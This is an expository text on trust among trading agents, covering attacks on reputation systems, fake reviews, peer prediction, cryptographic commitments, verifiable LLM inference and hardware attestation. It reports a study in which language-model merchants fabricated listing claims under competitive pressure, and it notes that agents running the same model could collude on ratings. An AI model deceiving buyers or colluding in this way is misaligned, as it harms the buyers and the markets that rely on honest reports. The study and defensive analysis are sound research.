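Suppose a seller that usually gets one prepaid job a round gets an order ten times as large, priced at 1,000 and costing 600 to fill. Cheating on it gains the seller 600, as much as cheating on ten ordinary jobs at once. Even if cheating ends all the seller's later business, honesty is more profitable only when *d* is at least 0.94, the same threshold as for the seller that ran ten copies of itself.

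If buyers count every outcome equally, the seller may not lose any later business. After four small deliveries, it can cheat on a large job and still be at the buyers' break-even point. After that, every five small deliveries offset two more large thefts. The seller earns 2,200 from those five deliveries and two thefts, compared with 1,000 if it had delivered all seven jobs, and the buyers lose 1,800 in total.

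If buyers weight outcomes by price, as Jøsang and Ismail suggested, a large theft counts as ten failures, and the seller needs 25 small deliveries to offset it. The buyers then break even overall, but the seller still has an incentive to cheat, because it earns 2,000 from the 26 jobs if it cheats on the large one and only 1,400 if it delivers it.

Delay has a similar effect. If bad reports take *L* rounds to appear, a cheat can take 100 in each of those rounds before buyers stop hiring it. Honesty then pays only when *d*^*L* ≥ 0.6. With one job a day and a 14-day delay, *d* must be at least 0.96 per day. Ratings cannot deter a seller that is about to leave.

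### Attacks on published trust models

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested trust models against deliberate attacks, whereas earlier researchers had mostly used sellers that cheated at random. They simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated half the time at random, and a third followed an attack strategy. Sellers earned a quarter of the price on an honest sale and the whole price on a fraudulent one. Buyers learned after 14 days whether they had been cheated and always reported truthfully, so none of the attacks relied on false reviews.

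The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's. Above 100%, cheating pays better than honesty.

| Trust model | Random cheating | Value imbalance | Reputation lag | Several attacks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 63% | 126% | 59% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 74% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 270% | 723% |
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 139% | 6,765% |
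| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 101% | 578% |

In the reputation lag attack, sellers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15, and then opened new accounts. The combined attack also used new accounts, so better identity checks would weaken both. The value imbalance attack needs only one account and beat four of the five models. The attackers didn't know which model the buyers were using, and Kerr and Cohen did not try to tune the strategies.

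TRAVOS did worse than the simpler beta system against value imbalance. To guard against lying reporters, a TRAVOS buyer stops consulting others once it has enough experience of a seller. Every reporter in this market was honest, so the precaution only made buyers miss their warnings when a seller started to cheat.

Basic Trunits, an earlier design by Kerr and Cohen, resists value imbalance by making sellers risk their reputation in proportion to the price. A seller must hold enough "trust units" to cover each sale. The market locks those units until the buyer reports, and the seller loses them if it cheated. But a seller that earns more units from honest sales than its business needs can use the surplus to cover dishonest ones.

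Kerr and Cohen did not test sellers that cheat and then leave for good, though they consider this extremely difficult to prevent. Sellers that stay can also alternate between honesty and cheating. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a malicious agent can exploit FIRE, ReGreT and several other models indefinitely by choosing a suitable cycle, but that no single fixed cycle can exploit a model called AER forever.

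### Fake reviews of hotels, restaurants and products

Fake reviews are hard to study in the field because a good one looks genuine. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) avoided identifying individual fakes by comparing two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked through it. If hotels were planting reviews, those with the most to gain should have had better reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and their neighbours should have had worse ones.

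Mayzlin and colleagues expected small independent hotels to have the most to gain from fake reviews, because a large owner that is caught puts all its hotels at risk. When TripAdvisor discovered that an executive at an Irish hotel had solicited positive reviews, it also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group. Across 2,931 US hotels, the researchers estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimated that a hotel next door to such an independent had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. For comparison, the average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor. These estimates assume that the two sites' users don't differ in how they judge independent and chain hotels.

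Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, found a similar pattern among restaurants on the review site Yelp, whose filter had flagged about 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have fake reviews, and chains were less likely to have them. Restaurants facing more competition received a greater number of unfavourable fake reviews. The filter surely makes mistakes, but data on businesses that Yelp caught in a sting supported the main results.

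*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) reports direct observations of Amazon sellers buying reviews. The sellers recruited customers in private Facebook groups, which averaged about 16,000 members. The customer bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a full refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24.

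The researchers followed some 1,500 of these products. According to their summary, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, average weekly ratings rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5 after recruiting began, then started to fall two weeks later. Many sellers also cut prices or advertised more while recruiting reviewers, so the effect of the reviews on sales is hard to isolate. But in March 2020 Amazon deleted reviews on a large scale, and sellers who had recruited reviewers shortly before that got little benefit from them. By comparing these sellers with others, He and colleagues estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

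Sellers of poor products appear to buy the most fake reviews, which could in theory work like advertising if sellers of good products bought the most instead. In the eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, their products' average ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1, one-star reviews became more common, and sales declined.

### Machine-written reviews and the US rule

Language models have made fake reviews cheaper to write. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) warns that the models can produce large volumes of varied, plausible text. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people trying to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Language models did no better. People were too suspicious of praise and easily fooled by fake criticism, while the models tended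 to label reviews as real.

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews took effect in October 2024. It bans creating, selling or buying fake reviews, including machine-written ones, and it bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The commission can seek civil penalties for knowing violations. The refunds for five-star reviews on Amazon would clearly break this rule. A platform does not break it merely by hosting a fake review. It is less clear whether a rule about consumer reviews covers ratings that one company's agent gives to another company's agent.

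### Verified purchases, weighting and detection

Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need a trustworthy way to check that the reviewer bought the product. Such checks make invented reviews more expensive, but every review in the Amazon trade came from a real purchase and carried the "Verified Purchase" label. Colluding agents could pass the same check by paying one another in a circle. If the marketplace takes a 10% commission, the two fake sales that get a newcomer hired for the prepaid job cost 20, and the newcomer can then steal 100. Each further theft requires fake sales that cost another 25.

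Weighting raters by their past accuracy, as TRAVOS does, limits the influence of habitual liars, but it also makes a good rater's false reports worth buying. The Amazon sellers recruited only reviewers with a history of past reviews, and asked them to write long reviews with photographs. A rater could also report accurately on dozens of small jobs and then lie about one large one, which is value imbalance on the rater's side.

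A platform can also look for fakes and delete them. Amazon eventually removed about half the reviews of the products that He and colleagues followed, and its choices seemed well targeted. But removal took over 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had already made their extra sales. Detectors that rely on wording may also fail on text from an unfamiliar model. Payments and the timing of reports are harder to disguise than prose, though a platform cannot see a refund paid through another company.

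### Peer prediction

A market can pay raters for honesty even if it can't check their reports. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's report on the same seller.

Suppose 80% of sellers are reliable and deliver 90% of the time, while the rest deliver 40% of the time. A buyer who received the work should expect the seller to deliver to the next buyer with probability 85%, while a buyer who was cheated should expect this with probability 60%. Simply paying raters to agree would fail, because even a cheated buyer would expect the next report to be good and would claim that the work arrived.

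The market instead converts a report of "delivered" into a forecast *f* of 0.85 and a report of "failed" into a forecast of 0.60. It then pays

10 × (1 − (*x* − *f*)²),

where *x* is 1 if the next buyer reports delivery and 0 if not.

| Report | Paid if next buyer reports delivery | Paid if next buyer reports failure | Average for a buyer who got the work | Average for a cheated buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
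| Delivered | 9.78 | 2.78 | 8.73 | 6.98 |
| Failed | 8.40 | 6.40 | 8.10 | 7.60 |

If the next buyer will be honest, a buyer earns the most by telling the truth in both cases. But if all buyers always report delivery, each earns 9.78, and anyone who reports a failure earns 8.40. This collusive outcome is also stable, and it pays more than the 8.50 that buyers average when everyone is honest. Human raters might need to talk to each other to reach it, but agents running the same model might each reach it by reasoning independently.

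A cheated buyer also gains only about 0.63 by telling the truth, so a slightly larger bribe would buy its silence. To outbid a full refund of 100, the market would have to multiply all its payments by 160. The payment to a buyer who reported delivery would then vary by 1,120 depending on what a stranger said.

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a version that subtracts the agreement expected between reports on unrelated jobs, so raters who always give the same answer earn nothing. Raters can still collude by basing their answers on something else they can all see, such as the seller's name.

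### Penalties for language-model merchants

Sellers' agents can also deceive buyers through their own product listings. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models wrote listings and competed for sales. Even when told to be honest, models under competitive pressure had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%. The platform could not check the claims in the listings and saw only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers had filed by mistake.

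The researchers' penalty, CARP, lowers a merchant's reputation by

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is its complaint rate, *r* is its reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The platform forgives complaints up to *τ*, which it sets slightly above the rate at which the least-complained-about merchants receive them. This works as long as nearly honest merchants are the largest group. In the simulation *τ* was 7.5%. Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a penalty that forgave nothing.

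The *λ* term makes penalties harsher for trusted merchants, on the theory that their victims are less likely to complain. Yang and colleagues set *λ* at 3.6 by assuming that a buyer misled by a top-rated merchant is less than a quarter as likely to complain as one misled by a bottom-rated one. The platform can't learn this ratio from complaints, so it needs some other knowledge of how often deceived buyers stay silent, though it needs no knowledge of any particular product.

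CARP protects buyers by cutting a dishonest merchant's sales. To see whether it also makes merchants more honest, the researchers added SPARC, a note sent to a merchant after its reputation falls. The note says that a recent change to the listing is hurting the merchant and tells it to reverse that change. To test whether any prompt to reflect would have the same effect, the researchers sent other merchants a placebo note of similar length at the same points, which asked them only to review their wording and workflow.

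The placebo changed fabrication by four percentage points at most, and adding the penalty to it made almost no difference. The penalty and a lasting version of the SPARC note together reduced fabrication by 57 points in Gemma-3-27B, to 16%, and by 62 points in Llama-3.3-70B, to 20%. These two models had fabricated the most. The reductions were 17 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the note appeared only after each drop in reputation, merchants went back to fabricating once their reputations recovered. All four models are well behind the current ones.

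Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since merchants stopped fabricating only when fabrication lost them sales. But no merchant received the SPARC note without a penalty, so some of the effect may come from merchants simply obeying an instruction to undo the last change. A merchant's principal could also stop the note from reaching its agent, and the penalty alone would then do little to make the agent honest.

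The study left colluding merchants for future work, and a penalty based on complaints gives them an obvious way to harm competitors. If an honest merchant gets five mistaken complaints per hundred sales, three false ones from a competitor's accomplices would push it over the threshold. Because of the *λ* term, each further complaint does the most damage to merchants with the best reputations.

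## Cryptographic commitment and proof without disclosure

Cryptography lets a buyer check some claims without relying on ratings or having to worry about who wrote them. A seller can show that it fixed its price before hearing the buyer's, or that it holds a licence without giving its name. Many of these methods start from commitment, a term that cryptographers and game theorists use differently.

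In cryptography, to commit to a value is to fix it now and reveal it later, without being able to change it in between. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling used the word for binding oneself to a course of action in a way that others know about. In one of his examples, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000 for it. If he pays more, he forfeits $5,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

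A sealed bid is a commitment only in the cryptographic sense. The bidder cannot change the amount, but it can refuse to reveal the bid, or reveal it and then refuse to pay.

### Hiding and binding

A commitment scheme is hiding if the commitment reveals nothing about the value inside, and binding if the party that made it cannot open it as a different value.

Suppose the parties to the prepaid job negotiate the price instead of fixing it at 100. The buyer could commit to an offer of 110 by sending the seller the offer's hash. The commitment is binding, because nobody can feasibly find another input with the same hash. But it is not hiding, because the seller can guess that the offer is a whole number between 60 and 140, hash all 81 candidates and find the match.

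The buyer can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number that it hashes together with the offer and keeps secret until it opens the commitment. With a 256-bit salt, the seller would have to try up to 2^256 salts for each candidate offer. If the buyer's program writes the salt directly after the offer, however, an offer of 11 with the salt 0738 and an offer of 110 with the salt 738 both produce the input 110738, and the buyer can open the commitment as either offer. Giving each part a fixed length prevents this.

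Torben Pedersen's 1991 scheme uses arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. With the prime 23, the powers of 2 run through eleven values (2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1) and then repeat, so adding a multiple of 11 to an exponent does not change the result. Calculating a power from its exponent is easy, but with a suitable prime of several hundred digits, nobody knows a feasible way to recover the exponent, called the discrete logarithm, from the power.

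The receiver of the commitment raises 2 to a secret exponent modulo 23 and publishes the result, say 3. To commit to the value *m*, the other party picks a random *r* and sends 2^*m* × 3^*r* modulo 23. If *m* is 4 and *r* is 2, the product is 16 × 9 = 144, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23, so the party sends 6.

The number 6 could also be a commitment to 5 with an *r* of 6, since 9 × 16 is also 144. Every possible *m* has an *r* that produces 6, so the receiver learns nothing about *m* from the 6, however much computing power it has. But a committer who knew both openings could use 2^4 × 3^2 = 2^5 × 3^6 to work out that 3 is 2^8. Opening the commitment in two ways is therefore as hard as finding this discrete logarithm, which is trivial with the prime 23 and infeasible with a large one.

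No commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding against unlimited computing power. If a commitment has a valid opening for every value, a powerful enough committer can find one for a different value. An agent with a large quantum computer could calculate discrete logarithms and so open its own Pedersen commitments to any value, but it still could not read other agents' old bids from their commitments.

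*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) points out a further weakness of the basic Pedersen scheme. Suppose a bidder publishes the commitment 6, which hides a bid of 4. A rival can multiply it by 2^2 to get 24, which is 1 modulo 23. This is a commitment to a bid of 6 with the same *r*. The rival has bid two more than the first bidder without knowing either bid, and can open its own commitment once the first bidder has opened theirs. Auctions therefore need commitments that rivals cannot alter in this way. In other applications, it is useful that multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values.

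### Refusing to open

In 1981 Manuel Blum asked how a divorced couple in different cities could flip a coin by telephone to decide who gets the car. His method relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but any good commitment scheme works. Alice commits to heads or tails, Bob calls out a guess, and Alice opens her commitment. Bob gets the car if he guessed right. The commitment hides Alice's choice until Bob has guessed and prevents her from changing it afterwards.

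But Alice knows the result before Bob does. If she has lost, she can hang up and blame the connection. If they then start again, being able to do this once raises her probability of winning from 50% to 75%. They could agree that hanging up counts as losing, but Alice would then lose the car if the connection really failed.

That rule also depends on Alice never wanting to lose, because the party that opens last can force whatever result the rule assigns to a refusal. Suppose two agents flip a coin to decide which of two sellers to audit, and a refusal to open a commitment means they audit seller B. If the agent that opens last wants B audited, it can open when the coin picks B and refuse when it picks A, so B is always audited.

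Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol between two parties can remove this advantage completely. At every point, each party needs a fallback result in case the other quits. Before they exchange any messages, their fallbacks agree only by chance, but by the end the fallbacks must always agree. In a protocol with *r* rounds, at least one message must therefore raise the agreement by at least on the order of 1/*r*, and a party can bias the coin by quitting around that point. More rounds can reduce the bias, and in 2009 Tal Moran, Moni Naor and Gil Segev found a protocol that keeps it to about the minimum Cleve's theorem allows.

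Cleve's limit applies when at least half the participants may cheat. An honest majority can together hold enough information to finish even if another participant quits. But an open market cannot easily guarantee an honest majority. Ferreira and Weinberg note that an online auctioneer could create thousands of fake bidders.

Sealed offers raise the same problem. Suppose the buyer in the prepaid job commits to paying at most 110 and the seller to accepting at least 90, and they have agreed to trade at the midpoint, 100. If the buyer opens first, the seller can see the 110, refuse to open, and ask for 110 in a new negotiation. The seller then gains half the gap between the two offers, which is 10 here and at most 40 if the buyer never offers more than 140 and the seller never asks for less than 60. A seller that forfeits a deposit of 40 for not opening therefore gains nothing by refusing. The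 deposit does not reduce the seller's incentive to take the 100 and not do the work.

### Why sealed bids need deposits

Ferreira and Weinberg studied auctions in which the auctioneer may cheat. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so everyone does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. If the bids are 5 and 10, the winner should pay 5. But bidders who communicate only with the auctioneer cannot see one another's bids, so the auctioneer can invent a bid of 9 and charge the winner 9.

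Commitments alone do not solve this. Every bidder commits, the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to everyone, and only then do the bidders open them, so the auctioneer must fix any fake bids before it sees the real ones. But the auction has to continue if a bidder fails to open, and the simplest rule is to treat the missing bid as zero. The auctioneer can exploit that rule by committing to fake bids of 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12, waiting for the real bids, and opening only the fakes below 10, so that the winner again pays 9.

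In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, each bidder that does not open its commitment therefore pays a fine to the winner. A fine paid to the auctioneer would not deter it from using fake bidders, because it would be paying itself. In the example, the auctioneer gains 4 by leaving 11 and 12 unopened but pays two fines, so any fine above 2 makes this unprofitable.

Whether a fine can be large enough to deter cheating in general depends on how the bidders' valuations are distributed. If very high valuations become rare quickly enough, a suitable fine makes honesty the auctioneer's most profitable strategy on average. For an intermediate class of distributions, fines can make the auctioneer's possible gain from cheating arbitrarily small but cannot always eliminate it. For some distributions where high valuations are even more common, the fine does not make the auction credible even with a single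 bidder, because the auctioneer can gain more from a well-placed fake bid than it loses in fines.

### Proof without disclosure

Opening a commitment reveals the whole value, which is often more than the other party needs to know. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which have three defining properties.

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
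- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. In formal terms, it could have produced an equally realistic record of the conversation by itself, without the prover.

Claus Schnorr's 1989 protocol lets an agent prove that it knows a secret key without revealing the key. Using the prime 23 again, suppose a seller's secret key is 7, so its public key is 2^7 mod 23, or 13.

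| Step | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The seller picks a random nonce, 3, and sends the first message | 2^3 | 8 |
| The buyer sends a random challenge | | 5 |
| The seller sends its response, keeping the remainder after division by 11 | 3 + 5 × 7 = 38 | 5 |
| The buyer raises 2 to the response | 2^5 = 32 | 9 |
| The buyer combines the first message, public key and challenge | 8 × 13^5, or 8 × 4 = 32 | 9 |

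The two results match because both are 2 raised to the power 3 + 5 × 7. A seller that knows the secret can always make them match, so the protocol is complete.

The proof is sound only if the prover sends the first message before learning the challenge. A cheat who knows the challenge will be 5 can pick a response, say 6, and work backwards to a first message that, multiplied by 13^5, gives 2^6. Modulo 23, 13^5 is 4 and 2^6 is 18, so the first message must be 16, because 16 × 4 = 64, which leaves 18. The cheat sends 16, receives the challenge 5, answers 6 and passes without knowing the secret. If the buyer sends any other challenge, the 6 fails. With only eleven possible challenges, a guess succeeds one time in eleven, so real systems choose from a vastly larger range.

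A party that could answer two challenges after the same first message would have to know the secret. In the example, the correct response to a challenge of 2 would be 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which becomes 6 after subtracting 11. Going from challenge 2 to challenge 5 raises the challenge by 3 and changes the response by −1, so three times the secret must equal −1, up to a multiple of 11, and the secret must be 7. An agent that uses the same nonce twice therefore reveals its key. Software is at particular risk because two copies restored from the same snapshot may generate the same "random" numbers. In 2010 hackers recovered the key Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software because the company had reused a nonce in a related signature scheme.

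The protocol is zero-knowledge because anyone can use the cheat's backwards calculation to produce records such as 16, 5, 6 without the secret, and these look just like records of honest conversations. So if a buyer picks its challenge at random, the resulting record does not help anyone find the secret, and the buyer cannot use it to convince anyone else.

A proof that outsiders can check needs a challenge that nobody chose. In Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir's 1986 method, the prover calculates the challenge by hashing the claim and its own first message. The prover cannot pick a challenge and then construct a first message to fit it, because changing the message changes the challenge unpredictably. If the prover includes a document in the hash, the proof becomes a digital signature on that document.

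### Computing on inputs that nobody shares

In the proofs described so far, one party has the secret. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. One method is secret sharing, in which each party splits its input into random-looking pieces.

Suppose three buyers paid the same seller 95, 100 and 120 and want to know the average. Each buyer splits its price into three shares. It picks the first two at random between 0 and 999, then chooses the third so that the three add up to the price after dropping the thousands. Each buyer keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

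| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Total without the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's price | 412 | 733 | 950 | 95 |
| B's price | 608 | 271 | 221 | 100 |
| C's price | 155 | 840 | 125 | 120 |
| Sum of shares held | 175 | 844 | 296 | 315 |

Each buyer announces only the sum of the shares it holds. The three sums add up to 1,315, or 315 without the thousands, so the average price is 105. Any two shares of a price are random numbers that give no information about it. But if A and B tell each other their prices, they can subtract both from 315 to find C's, and no protocol that reveals the total can prevent that.

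This protocol is safe if the buyers are honest but curious, meaning that they follow the rules but try to learn whatever they can from the messages they receive. If C were malicious, it could wait for the others to announce 175 and 844 and then announce 196 instead of 296, which would lower the average to about 72. The buyers could prevent this by publishing a Pedersen commitment to every share. Multiplying the commitments to C's three shares gives a commitment to their sum, which C could open with 296 but not with 196. (The shares would then have to wrap around at the same number as the exponents instead of at 1,000.) C could still refuse to announce anything, or distort the average by entering a false price at the start.

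Each party can add its shares alone, but multiplying secret values requires the parties to exchange further messages. Researchers have applied secure multiparty computation to language models, whose calculations consist largely of multiplications. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead to communication.

Danish farmers used the technique commercially in January 2008. They held contracts to supply sugar beet to Danisco, the country's only beet processor, and wanted to trade them after the European Union cut its support for sugar. Peter Bogetoft and colleagues explained in their 2009 report on the auction that bids would reveal a farmer's financial position, which Danisco could exploit in later negotiations. The farmers also did not want their own association to hold the bids alone, and a consultancy would have been expensive.

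About 1,200 farmers stated how much they would buy or sell at each of some 4,000 possible prices. Each bid was split into three shares, one each for Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that built the system. Their computers took about half an hour to find the price at which supply met demand, and farmers traded contracts for some 25,000 tonnes. The system assumed that its operators were "honest but curious", meaning that they would follow the protocol but might try to learn what they could from the data they received. Any two of them could have pooled their shares to read every bid, so the farmers' privacy depended on Danisco and the association having opposing interests.

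### Proving a budget, a credential or a delivery

An agent might prove to a seller that it can pay without revealing how much it has. Suppose a buyer has 340 in the bank and wants to prove that it has at least 100. The bank signs a Pedersen commitment to 340, and anyone can turn this into a commitment to the difference, 240. The buyer writes 240 in binary, as 11110000, and commits to each digit separately. It then uses a variant of Schnorr's protocol to prove that each digit is 0 or 1, and shows that the digits, weighted by their place values, add up to the committed difference.

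If the balance were 90, the difference would be −10. The arithmetic wraps around at a huge prime, so −10 becomes a number far too large to write in eight binary digits, and the proof would fail. Without the check on digits, the overdrawn buyer would pass.

This proof shows that the bank certified a sufficient balance when it signed. The buyer may have spent the money since, or may be showing the same balance to ten sellers at once. A seller that needs to be sure of payment has to get the money locked up.

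Credentials work similarly. A licensing body signs a list of facts about a seller, and the seller proves that it holds a validly signed list showing an unexpired licence, without revealing its name or licence number. Sun and colleagues warn that confirming a provider's identity does not show that it can do the job. In the prepaid job, a licence should change the buyer's decision only if licensed sellers deliver more reliably than unlicensed ones.

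A seller can sometimes prove that the work it delivered is correct. If the job is to sort a large set of records, a fixed rule determines whether the result is right, and a zero-knowledge proof can establish that the output is the input in sorted order. Payment can then depend on the proof, so the seller would gain nothing by not doing the work. But Sun and colleagues found that some agent marketplaces record evidence about the work and then release the money without checking that evidence. Most of the work people hire language-model agents to do, such as writing a persuasive report, has no fixed rule for correctness, so it can't be proved correct in this way.

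### Proving which model produced an answer

A buyer may instead want to know that the provider ran the model the buyer paid for. A provider can save money by secretly substituting a smaller model, or one with less precise weights, and the buyer sees only the text it produces. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. With each answer, the provider gives a proof that running the committed model on the committed input produces exactly that output. In a demonstration described in the paper, an agent used a machine-learning model to decide whether to authorise a payment, and recorded the hash of such a proof on a blockchain for later audit.

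To make such a proof, the provider turns the model's calculations into equations between whole numbers. Most of these equations are long sums, which a verifier can check with a method called sumcheck, without repeating the additions. For example, the provider might claim that *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*, added up over all four cases in which *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, comes to 9.

1. The prover adds up over *y* only and sends the result, 5*x* + 2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9.
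2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 4, which makes the expression 22.
3. The prover sends the original formula with *x* set to 4, which is 14*y* + 4. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 4 and 18, and confirms that they add up to 22.
4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 3, and gets 46. It checks this against a single value of the original formula, 4 + 6 + 36 = 46.

A prover that claimed 10 would have to send a false expression in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so a random *x* would almost certainly expose the difference. As in Schnorr's protocol, the prover must commit before it knows the challenge. Each additional variable doubles the number of terms in the sum but adds only one round, so a sum of a billion terms needs about 30 rounds. In a real proof, the verifier makes the final check against the committed weights and intermediate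 results.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that proving still takes a lot of computation because the prover must account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and AI chips are poorly suited to the arithmetic. The table shows results that each system's developers measured on a single GPU. The GPUs and guarantees differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

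| System | Model size | Tokens processed | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 s | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 s | About 18.8 MB per request | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | No |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | No |

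The figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. Solberg's own system is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because of a faster GPU. Xia and colleagues also list a claim by the company Attestable that it can prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. This claim comes from the company's blog and has not been peer reviewed.

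With Sable, proving an answer takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it with Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as computing it with a standard fast server. Checking a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 19 seconds on one processor core, and Solberg puts the price of producing one at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving a job that used a million tokens in separate requests of that length would cost about $16 and take more than six hours of GPU time. A buyer might pay that to settle a dispute over a valuable job, but would hardly pay to prove every message in a negotiation.

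The systems also differ in what they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's most likely next word or word fragment. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check random sampling and does not detect when the provider cuts a reply short. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply and the rule for stopping. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would leak enough to reconstruct the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

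Both systems prove a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results can change with the hardware and the order of operations. The provider must also serve this version. On a standard text, Sable's version and the original agree on the most likely token 86.3% of the time. A buyer that chose a model for its published test scores should therefore ask for the scores of the version it will get.

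### Cheaper checks and what they miss

A provider can reduce the computation needed by proving only a random sample of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Allen and colleagues describe a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values. The verifier then picks one output and traces a random path back through the network, checking the values along it. Committing to the values of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. The sampled proof was larger, at 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, but the verifier checked it in 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds. The method is designed to catch a provider that runs a different model. Allen and colleagues say that security against a provider that fabricates the intermediate values is still an open problem.

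*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) samples the calculations of the ordinary floating-point model and allows for rounding errors. It doesn't need a whole-number version of the model, but its guarantee is looser. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending the whole request to a smaller model, affects nearly all of the computation. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% requires more samples, and a proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work. Xia and colleagues note that special hardware can provide assurance much faster than proofs can, but the buyer must then trust the chip's manufacturer.

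### Correct computation on bad data

A seller could commit to an invented sales ledger and give a valid proof that its sales total a million. The proof would show that the entries add up and that the seller has not changed them since committing to them, but not that the sales happened. A signature from a bank or a customer on each entry would help, because the buyer could then rely on the signer instead of the seller. Allen and colleagues make the same point about web data, where a system can prove that a weather report came from a particular site but not that the report is accurate. Song likewise leaves out of scope whether the information an agent gets from outside tools is true.

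A commitment to a model also does not show how good the model is. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment and see which model it refers to. If the weights are secret, the customer knows only that the same committed model produced each answer, and that model may have been poor from the start. A proof does not protect against prompt injection either, because the output still comes from the committed model even when the model has followed instructions from a malicious web page.

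Suppose the seller in the prepaid job proves that it used a particular model, and that model does such jobs properly 65% of the time. The proof assures the buyer that the seller didn't substitute another model. But the chance of getting proper work is 65%, below the 71% at which paying 100 in advance is worthwhile, so the buyer should refuse.

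## Attestation: showing which code a counterpart runs

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about which code it has loaded, which a distant party can check. A buyer that trusts the hardware can then find out what a seller is running with far less computation than a proof of inference needs. Blockchain operators already use such hardware widely. According to Allen and colleagues, it helps construct nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

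The buyer in the prepaid job wants to know that the seller's machine has loaded a particular program, that the program behaves well, and that the program controls what the seller does. Remote attestation supports only the first of these. The hardware would produce an equally valid signature for a program written to keep the 100 and do nothing. Even if a well-behaved program finishes the job, its operator can withhold the result.

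### From the root key to the verdict

The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. The table applies that vocabulary to the prepaid job.

| Step | What happens | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | The chip's manufacturer installs a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key | Endorser |
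| Measurement | The seller's machine hashes each piece of software before starting it | Attester |
| Nonce | The verifier sends a new random number | Verifier |
| Quote | The seller's hardware signs the hashes together with the nonce | Attester |
| Reference value | The software's developer publishes the hash that a genuine copy should have | Reference value provider |
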